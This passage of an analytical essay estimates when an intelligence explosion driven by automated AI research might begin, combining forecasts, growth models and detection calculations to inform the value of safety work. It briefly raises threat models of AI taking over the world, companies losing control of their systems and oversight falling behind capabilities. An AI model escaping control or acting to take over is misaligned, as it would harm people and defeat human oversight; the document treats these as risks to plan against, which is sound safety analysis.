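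The one-year results would be almost the same if the pace of software progress jumped once and then stayed constant. To fit three years of progress into one, software has to advance six times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden spread the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32, so it is at least sixfold in 60% of draws. Ten years of progress in one year requires a factor of 20, which the initial speed-up reaches in 17% of draws. Acceleration matters more over four months. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in that time would be 21%, about half of what the simulation gives.

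So the 60% depends heavily on the size of the initial jump, which is mostly a matter of judgement. Five AI researchers' estimates of the overall speed-up implied that software progress would become about 10 times faster, but their estimates of the separate sources of speed-up implied 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

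Their median r is also uncertain. They start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to 4, because better software also makes AI researchers more capable and because the estimate omits improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would not grow, to 1.7 because hardware would not reach new scales where improvements are easy to find, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

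The cut from 4 to 3 may be too small. Davidson and Houlden give labour and computing equal weight and assume that σ is 1. If computing for experiments has grown at least as fast as labour, their equation gives a cut from 4 to 2 or less, and the remaining steps bring r to about 0.8, below the threshold. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are close to full size and that companies cannot run more of these than before. But if such experiments are indispensable, σ may well be below 1, which would make an explosion less likely. Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

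### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim's supporters have not justified the assumptions about growth it depends on. His reasons for doubt include the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits, and he argues that the defences by Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom do not overcome them.

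The argument is strongest against a long explosion, in which the gains must stay large through many rounds to take AI from the human level to far beyond it. Supporters must show that no limit takes effect along the way. The history of technology supports the critics. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh quotes Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen on a "complexity brake", the idea that the problems AI must solve to become more intelligent may get harder faster than AI improves.

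One reply is that these fields lacked the feedback loop through which better software would produce more AI researchers. Better seeds, for example, did not produce more agricultural researchers. Researchers also now have estimates of r, which already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Chalmers did not have these estimates in 2010. But they fall on both sides of 1, so they only partly answer Thorstad's complaint about unsupported assumptions.

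Ord's work on measurement weakens another common argument for diminishing returns, which some papers base on linear progress in computer chess. Elo ratings have risen linearly, but they are logarithmic, so strength measured by the odds of winning has grown exponentially. Thorstad's target is ambiguous in the same way, because "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no clear meaning without an agreed scale.

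Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt a long intelligence explosion, but they are weaker reasons to doubt a short one. For planning safety work, this is the main weakness of Thorstad's case, because planners don't need to assume a long explosion. Three years of progress in one year would leave little time to react, even if AI then stopped improving. Davidson and Houlden themselves rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless a fundamentally new approach to AI appears.

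### What AI researchers expect

People who build AI systems disagree about the limits too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what might hold it back, how companies would use such systems and what governments should do.

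Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. But in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

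Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. But these companies also attract people who believe automation is coming, and sceptics pointed out that the companies have to impress investors. Academics described the opposite pressure, because talking about an intelligence explosion can damage their reputation at a university.

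The interviews are more useful as a list of possible limits than as a forecast. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may not be typical. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic reported in 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

Even if AI research accelerates, its effects on the rest of the world may come more slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems far better than people might not speed up technological progress much, because running scientific experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulation all take time.

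If so, an explosion inside an AI company might take years to change medicine or manufacturing, which would delay many of the benefits and some of the dangers. The delay would do less to slow the feedback loop, which runs inside the company, and it would give little protection if the company lost control of its systems. In the master formula, slow institutions mainly affect q, the probability of a catastrophe. They can raise q as well as lower it, because safeguards also depend on institutions.

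### From the limits to a probability

The probability of an explosion once AI does all the research depends on what counts as an explosion. A reasonable definition is three years' worth of total AI progress in one year, from software improvements alone.

The limits on an intelligence explosion are not independent, so the chance of getting past all of them can't be found by multiplying the chances of getting past each one. For five limits, each with an 80% chance of not stopping the explosion, multiplying would give 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. But AI that learns more from small experiments would ease the shortage of computing power and might also need fewer long training runs. A minimum generation time also should not count as a full obstacle, because it rules out infinite growth but still allows three years of progress in one year.

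A better method is to estimate the chance of an explosion separately for each answer to the most important open question, whether research depends on full-size experiments. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it does, and that the chance of an explosion is then only 15%. If it doesn't, suppose the chance is 60%, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The overall chance is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 60%, or 42%. The same calculation for ten years of progress in one year, with 2% and 20% in place of 15% and 60%, gives about 13%.

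The 40% and the 15% are judgements, and readers can substitute their own. If the chance of a computing bottleneck is 20%, the probability of three years' progress in one year rises to 51%. If the chance is 70%, it falls to 29%. Growth in the stock of chips would raise these figures, and deliberate pauses would lower them. On current evidence, a probability near zero or one would be hard to defend.

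This probability also links forecasts of automation to the date distribution. If full automation has a 50% chance of arriving in a given period and a 42% chance of then leading to an explosion, p(t) for that period is 21%. The other 29 percentage points belong under "never", unless a later change, such as a much larger supply of chips, could still set off an explosion.

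## Turning forecasts into a date distribution

Forecasters give dates for events related to an intelligence explosion but rarely for its start, so a planner has to infer the start date from those forecasts.

### Which event each forecast dates

Most published forecasts are about AI that can do all AI research, AI that beats professionals at nearly all desk work, or transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation. Automated AI research is the closest of these to the start of an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop cannot drive most progress while people still do most of the research.

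Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, forecast this event in March 2026. He gave a 25% chance of full automation by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, according to the blog Multiplier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects it sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

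Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects AI to take over desk work much later. The panel was asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

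Ord's forecast for transformative AI, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals weren't what people intended, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The same essay cites Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

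| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
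| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defined it | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defined it | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |

Averaging these dates would be a mistake. The average of Greenblatt's 2031 and the experts' 2050 is about 2040, but it is not a date for anything in particular. The conditions differ too. The panel's medians apply only if AGI arrives this century, so a planner has to multiply the probabilities by 0.8. This leaves about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and moves the experts' median from 2050 to the late 2050s. (The result is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median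 expert on the other.)

Before comparing forecasts, a planner should convert them all to the same event, which requires an estimate of the time between events. People who forecast several events provide one. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt gives a median of early 2031 for automated AI research, meaning the point at which a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median for AI that dominates top experts is mid-2032. Someone who shares his views could therefore turn a forecast of expert-dominating AI into one of automated AI research by moving it about 18 months earlier.

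The gap would be longer for someone who doubts that automated research would accelerate. It could also be longer for the panel's AGI, which must be on sale, affordable and competent in every office occupation. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level, because some of the experience needed comes only with time. No published figure establishes how much earlier AI research would be automated than all other desk work. Five years is a reasonable guess for the panel's forecast, but the resulting distribution is sensitive to it.

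### Direct evidence on automation

Since mid-2026, forecasters have also had measurements from inside the companies. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that needs only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate Anthropic's data on levels of automation and get a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. But the first quarter of the work is probably the easiest to automate, and five months is a short period to extrapolate from.

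Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, based on how long its AI agents ran. They point out that this is not a measure of effective research labour. An agent can spend a day on something a person would finish in an hour, or on something nobody needed. OpenAI's computing power also grew over the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much of the extra research activity came from the agents. People still had to steer the work.

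A third measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. Chan and colleagues note that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that take human experts several months.

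This date depends heavily on the doubling time. In May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% reliability. Mid-2028 is about 26 months later. If the task length doubles every three months, it grows about 400-fold by then, to roughly seven months of full-time work, but if it doubles every seven months, it grows only 13-fold, to about a week. METR's tasks also have clear goals and results that are easy to check, and Greenblatt thinks not much current AI research is straightforwardly like that.

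Another approach is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast when the "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that the current speed-up was 2 times, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that the speed-up would be 20 times when the automated coder arrived. On these estimates, the speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

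Nobody knows the current speed-up well. Anthropic's employees estimated about 4 times in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 4 times, the automated coder arrives in September 2027, and starting from 1.2 times, it arrives in May 2029. If growth is exponential, even this large a disagreement about the current speed-up moves the date by less than two years. An automated coder would not be a full AI researcher, since it might still lack the judgement to choose good experiments.

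The most important new evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It estimated that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the earlier rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so Lifland and colleagues infer that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help.

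This result was the main reason they moved their forecasts earlier. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. A surprise like this could mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. When METR tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If AI still accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the AI-driven part would range from 1.08 to 2.5 times. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. The finding is a good reason to move forecasts earlier, but it is too uncertain to support a forecast for 2027 on its own.

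### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some famous forecasts were much too early, including Good's for the twentieth century. Good claimed only slightly better than even odds, so his miss is weak evidence against him as a forecaster, but it does show how little an expert could know about the date 35 years ahead.

Over the past two years, most errors have instead been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, as Li and colleagues recount, OpenAI released an AI-written proof for one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, along with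 a version for the proof checker Lean. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

The panel's short-term forecasts had the same problem. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the Mythos result was already within 20 minutes of that figure.

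Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. One of their boldest forecasts, Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027, can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that this prediction will be clearly wrong by the middle of that year.

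*AI 2027* did fairly well, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) were grading their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They first found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. At 65%, the scenario's period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027.

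These results justify moving some forecasts earlier by more than others. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, and they underestimated its revenue. But most correctly expected no large effects on economy-wide output or employment by now. AI research has many checkable results and happens inside the companies that build the systems. The recent errors are therefore a stronger reason to bring forward forecasts of automated AI research than forecasts of AI that can do every office job.

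Forecasters also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) describes timelines getting shorter in 2023 and 2024, longer in 2025 and shorter again in 2026. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because medians can move by a year or more in three months, a planner should keep the distribution wide and expect to revise it.

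### Fitting a curve to two probabilities

Most forecasters publish only two or three probabilities, but the master formula requires one for every period. A curve fitted to the published probabilities can fill in the rest. A common choice for waiting times is the log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so past dates get no probability and there is a long tail of late dates.

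Two stated probabilities determine the curve. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability p₁ that the event happens within t₁ years and p₂ that it happens within t₂ years. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that have those probabilities to their left. For example, z is −0.674 for 25%, 0 for 50% and 0.674 for 75%. Then:

**σ = (ln t₂ − ln t₁) / (z₂ − z₁)**

**μ = ln t₁ − σz₁**

Here μ is the logarithm of the median waiting time and σ measures how spread out the curve is (in the previous section, σ stood for the elasticity of substitution). The probability that the event happens within t years is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z = (ln t − μ)/σ. In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.INV gives z from the area, and NORM.S.DIST gives the area from z.

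Greenblatt's forecast gives 25% within 2.5 years and 50% within 5, counting from March 2026:

1. σ = (ln 5 − ln 2.5) / (0 + 0.674) = 0.693/0.674 = 1.03.
2. μ = ln 5 = 1.61.
3. The end of 2030 is 4.8 years away. (ln 4.8 − 1.61)/1.03 = −0.04, which gives 48%.
4. The end of 2040 is 14.8 years away. (ln 14.8 − 1.61)/1.03 = 1.06, which gives 85%.

The curve puts 48% on the period to the end of 2030, 37% on 2031 to 2040, and 15% on later dates. The 48% includes about 3% for the months between March and December 2026, which have passed without full automation. Removing that 3% and scaling the rest up to 100% gives 47%, 38% and 15%.

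The curve gives a 4% probability by the end of 2026, 16% by the end of 2027 and 29% by the end of 2028, compared with 7%, 19% and 30% in Greenblatt's other published figures. The fit is good enough for periods of several years, though the curve slightly understates the chance of very early dates.

A log-normal curve can understate the chance of very late dates, and it does so by a lot for Ord's forecast. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years and a median of 12 years, and fitting the curve to those two figures gives a σ of 1.04. The curve reaches 10% after 3.2 years, close to Ord's 3, but it reaches 90% after 45 years, compared with Ord's 100 years. This matters little if everything after 2040 goes into one period, but it would matter for a calculation that treats 2070 and 2120 differently.

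The curve also assumes that the event will happen eventually. If a forecaster gives some probability to "never", the planner should fit the curve to the forecaster's dates conditional on the event happening, then multiply the curve by the probability that it happens.

### Three distributions over three periods

Three periods are enough for most planning: through 2030, 2031 to 2040, and after 2040 or never. Three distributions for the date when AI research is fully automated cover most of the disagreement among forecasters.

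The short distribution is based on the AI Futures Project's forecast. If "likely in 2027" means a 60% chance by the end of that year, and the curve is as spread out as Greenblatt's, the chance of automation by the end of 2030 is 93%. But the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and a one in five chance that a slowdown delays automation beyond 2030 would lower the figure to about 75%. Most of the remaining probability should go in the 2030s.

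The middle distribution averages Greenblatt's and Ord's forecasts. Ord's dates first need to move two years earlier, to allow for the time between automated research and transformative AI, so that both forecasts are about the same event. Ord's forecast then gives about 28% by the end of 2030, 31% for 2031 to 2040 and 41% for later. The average is 37%, 35% and 28% for the same periods. Both forecasts predate METR's investigation of Anthropic, which is a reason to round towards earlier dates.

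The long distribution follows the expert panel, with its dates moved five years earlier. This gives a 25% chance by 2034 and a 50% chance by 2045, if AGI arrives this century. After fitting the curve and multiplying by 0.8, the chance of full automation is 11% by the end of 2030 and 34% by the end of 2040. The 2030 figure depends heavily on the five-year shift. It would be 5% with a two-year shift and 25% with a ten-year shift.

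| Full automation of AI research | To 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | After 2040 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Middle | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Long | 10% | 25% | 65% |

Full automation leads to an explosion only if progress then accelerates enough, and the estimate for that was 42%. Multiplying the first two columns by 0.42, moving the difference to the last column and rounding to the nearest 5% gives the distributions for the start date:

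| Start date of an intelligence explosion | To 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | After 2040 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Middle | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Long | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The last column is large even in the short distribution because it includes every case in which AI takes over the research but no explosion follows. It has to be split into "after 2040" and "never" before calculating the value of safety work, since the leverage is zero if an explosion never starts. If the same 42% applies to automation after 2040, the probability of an explosion after that date is about 2% in the short distribution and at most 10% in the middle one. In the long distribution it is about 20%, if the panel's 20% chance of no AGI this century counts as "never".

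All three distributions use a 42% chance that automation leads to an explosion, which makes them easy to compare, but people who expect early automation often think an explosion is likely too. With an 80% chance instead, the short distribution would be 60%, 16% and 24%. The middle distribution is the best default on current evidence, because the short one relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company and the long one relies on a panel that recently underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve.

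## Allowing for uncertainty that better forecasts do not remove

Even if everyone knew that AI would take over all AI research on 1 January 2030, and had the right equation for the feedback loop, they could not say whether progress would be ten times faster by 2031, 2035 or 2080. Researchers know the equation's most important exponent only roughly, and improvements come at irregular times.

### How much depends on ε

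The time to the blow-up date is 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate of software quality and ε determines how strongly better software speeds up further progress. In the table, g stays at the earlier value of 0.154 a month and only ε changes.

| ε | r, if β is 1.01 | Time to the blow-up date | Improvement in software before progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
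| 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.4 years | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 54 years | 10¹⁰⁰-fold |

Researchers can't use historical data to tell these three cases apart. The 90% interval for r in computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09, includes all of them, along with values at which progress would slow down.

The same error in ε also shifts the blow-up date much more when ε is small. If ε is 0.39 ± 0.05, the blow-up date is 15 to 19 months away. If ε is 0.1 ± 0.05, the date is 3.6 to 10.8 years away.

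### Improvements that arrive at random

The equation treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues replace it with a model in which software improves in steps:

1. When software quality is A, the next improvement arrives after a random wait, which averages 1/(κA^ε), where κ is a constant.
2. The improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, so h is 0.1 for a 10% improvement.
3. The average wait for the following improvement is then shorter by a factor of (1 + h)^ε, provided that ε is positive.

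The waits follow an exponential distribution, so someone who has already waited a month should expect the same further wait as someone who has just started.

If every improvement doubles software quality and ε is 0.39, the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, which add up to 19 months. Any actual wait may be much shorter or longer than its average.

The randomness does not change the threshold. Li and colleagues prove that the model is certain to blow up if r is above 1 and never blows up otherwise. But the blow-up date is now random, and its spread depends on the size of the improvements.

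| Size of each improvement | Average time to the blow-up date | 90% range | Chance of a blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Short and long waits mostly cancel out over hundreds of small improvements, but if progress consists of a few tenfold jumps, one long wait near the beginning can double the total time. For the same average date and initial rate of arrival, the date is also harder to predict when improvements vary in size than when they are all the same size.

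Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Li and colleagues treat the size as a free parameter because no measurement corresponds to it directly, and what counts as one improvement depends partly on how it is defined.

### Why the forecast does not get relatively sharper

In this model, the error in forecasting the date, measured in months, shrinks once the explosion is under way, but it stays the same size relative to the time remaining. After each improvement, the rest of the process is a copy of the original with every wait shortened by the same factor, so the distribution of the remaining time keeps its shape.

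When each improvement is a doubling, the remaining time averages 4.22 times the current expected doubling time. There is a 90% chance that it is between 2.15 and 7.10 times that doubling time.

| Doublings since full automation | Expected time to the next doubling | Average time remaining | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 6.4 months | 3.3 to 10.8 months |
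| 8 | 0.5 months | 2.2 months | 1.1 to 3.7 months |

The top of the range is always 3.3 times the bottom, even though the forecaster knows ε exactly. A forecaster who didn't know ε could learn about it over time, but that would reduce a different part of the uncertainty.

This matters for any response that takes a long time to prepare. Suppose a government needs 12 months to put emergency rules into effect and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up date. It has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months on the day of full automation, so the government has to begin before that day. If it waits until then, it has a 14% chance of being too late. AI could also become dangerous well before the blow-up date, which would leave even less time.

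### An infinite average wait

The waiting time is much more uncertain when ε is unknown. Suppose ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.78, so that its average is still 0.39. With smooth progress, the wait for the blow-up date is longer than ten years if ε is below 1/(0.154 × 120), or 0.054, which has a probability of 0.054/0.78, or 7%. The wait is longer than twenty years if ε is below 0.027, which has a probability of 3.5%. Each time the wait doubles, the probability of exceeding it halves, a pattern statisticians call a 1/t tail.

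That decline is so slow that the average wait is infinite, even though every positive value of ε leads to a blow-up and the median wait is only 17 months. Waits of 10 to 20 years have a probability of about 3.5% and add nearly six months to the average. Waits of 20 to 40 years are half as likely but twice as long, so they add about the same amount, as does every further doubling.

Li and colleagues prove that the average wait is infinite whenever the probability density for ε is continuous and above zero at ε = 0. They also consider a more realistic case, where a distribution for r that matches the interval for computer vision gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. A better estimate of ε would make long waits less likely, but the average would stay infinite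 unless the estimate ruled out values close to zero.

Most of these long waits would probably not end in an explosion. If ε were 0.054, software would have to improve more than 10¹⁸-fold before progress became ten times faster. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because of computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. Such slow cases belong under "never" in the date distribution. The 42% chance that automation leads to an explosion already excludes most of them, because it covers only cases with three years of progress in one year, so a planner shouldn't subtract them again.

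### How soon an observer could detect acceleration

Chan and colleagues want companies to report data that would help governments detect the onset of an explosion, although they admit that an explosion is hard to define precisely. Li and colleagues calculate how quickly an ideal observer could detect the onset. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows how often improvements came at the start and how much each one would shorten the wait for the next if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides once whether progress is steady or has been accelerating from the beginning.

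For small improvements, the number needed is approximately:

**n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)**

Here z depends on the acceptable chance of error and is 1.645 for 5%. The calculation for 10% improvements, which is only an illustration, goes as follows:

1. ℓ = 0.39 × ln 1.1 = 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372.
2. (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) = 32.5^(1/3) = 3.19.
3. ℓ^(−2/3) = 8.98.
4. n = 3.19 × 8.98 = 28.6, or about 29 improvements.

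The formula is an approximation, and the exact minimum is 30 improvements. After those 30, which take 11.4 months on average, software is 17 times better than at the start and progress is three times faster. On average, 5.6 of the expected 17 months remain.

The observer needs this long because steady and accelerating progress look almost the same at first. Even if progress is accelerating, the expected wait between improvements has fallen by only 31% after ten of them, and individual waits often differ from their average by more than that. Later improvements provide much more evidence.

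The size of the improvements also matters. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months and leaves about ten months. If each is a doubling, nine are enough, but they take 17.3 months and leave fewer than two months on average. By then, progress is already more than ten times faster than at the start.

A real observer would know less. If the initial rate is unknown, the calculations suggest that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. For 10% improvements, that means about 45, which take nearly 14 months. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every acceleration, because a weak enough one looks just like steady progress.

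Improvements are also hard to count. Li and colleagues give the example of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, three of which it withdrew a day later because of a sign error. A manuscript may contain no new idea, or one that doesn't speed up AI research.

However, a real observer may have evidence that the model leaves out, such as company records of how much research AI does without help. The calculated limit applies only to what observers can learn from the timing of improvements, so other evidence might still give early warning.

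### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Li and colleagues state several limits of their model, and call their numbers illustrations rather than forecasts:

- Improvements are independent of each other and never make software worse.
- The exponent ε stays constant, so progress never approaches a ceiling.
- The main model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, as well as the delays that would rule out a blow-up date.
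- The dates depend on which definition of "doubling time" one uses.

The best-known forecast of this kind assumed a constant ε, and that assumption failed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) modeled the human population with the same equation that describes the feedback loop in AI. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population would be better at overcoming the hazards of nature and would grow faster. Their curve typically differed from the 24 population estimates by only about 7%, and it corresponds to an ε of 1.01, with a margin of about 0.01. No estimate of ε for AI is nearly as precise.

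They also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the blow-up date. Charlemagne could have dated it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while the forecasters of 1960 could date it to within about 10. The error in years shrank thirtyfold, but as a share of the time remaining it fell only from about a quarter to about 15%. The errors came from imperfect data rather than random waits, but a planner would have faced much the same problem as in the model of Li and colleagues.

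The 1960 equation gives a population of 179 billion a year before its blow-up date of November 13, 2026. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations figure cited by DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Better data would not have exposed the mistake. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined the claim with estimates up to 2023 and found that the accelerating growth that began around 1700 points to a blow-up in 2030, only about three years later than the original date. The forecasters had measured the trend well, but it ended when people chose to have fewer children.

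*Doomsday* itself discussed such a change. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population constant by limiting the average family to slightly more than two children. Rocha thinks von Foerster's larger point was that past data can't predict the future of systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

AI research is such a system too, because companies and governments can respond to what they see. Li and colleagues calculate what would happen if companies moved some of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety. With the central values of λ and β, permanently moving half of them would only postpone the blow-up date from 17 months to about 44. If the share instead kept growing, reaching 47% when software was ten times better and 85% when it was a thousand times better, there would be no blow-up and growth would be exponential at a steady rate. In a related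 example, oversight still falls behind AI's capabilities even without a blow-up. The date therefore depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, which measuring ε cannot reveal.

### Using probabilities instead of an average date

All these results concern the time after AI takes over the research, so their uncertainty adds to the uncertainty about the start date. If ε is about 0.39, they add little. With doublings, the random waits have a standard deviation of seven months, while the middle half of the curve fitted to Greenblatt's forecast for full automation runs from 2.5 to 10 years after March 2026. Seven months matter little when choosing between decade-long periods, but they matter a great deal to anyone who has to act during the explosion.

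The practical rule is never to put an average date into the master formula. An average gave the wrong answer even with only two possible dates, and with a 1/t tail there is no finite average. A forecaster could get one by cutting off the tail, but the result would depend on the cutoff. In the example where ε is between 0 and 0.78, counting every wait longer than ten years as ten years gives an average of 2.5 years. A cutoff of a hundred years gives 4.1 years, and a thousand gives 5.7.

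The expected value of safety work can be finite even when the expected date of the explosion is infinite, because it averages lives saved rather than years. Suppose the explosion starts in 4 years with a probability of 1/2, in 8 years with a probability of 1/4, in 16 years with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds two years to the average wait, so the average is infinite. Now suppose a unit of work saves 16,000 lives if the explosion starts in 4 years, and half as many each time the wait doubles. The possibilities then contribute 8,000, 2,000, 500 and so on, for an expected value of about 10,700 lives.

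Even if the leverage never fell, the expected value would be only 16,000 lives, because the probabilities add up to 1. It could be infinite only if the leverage grew without limit as the date moved further away. That can't happen while the number of lives at stake is finite, since no work can remove more than the whole risk.

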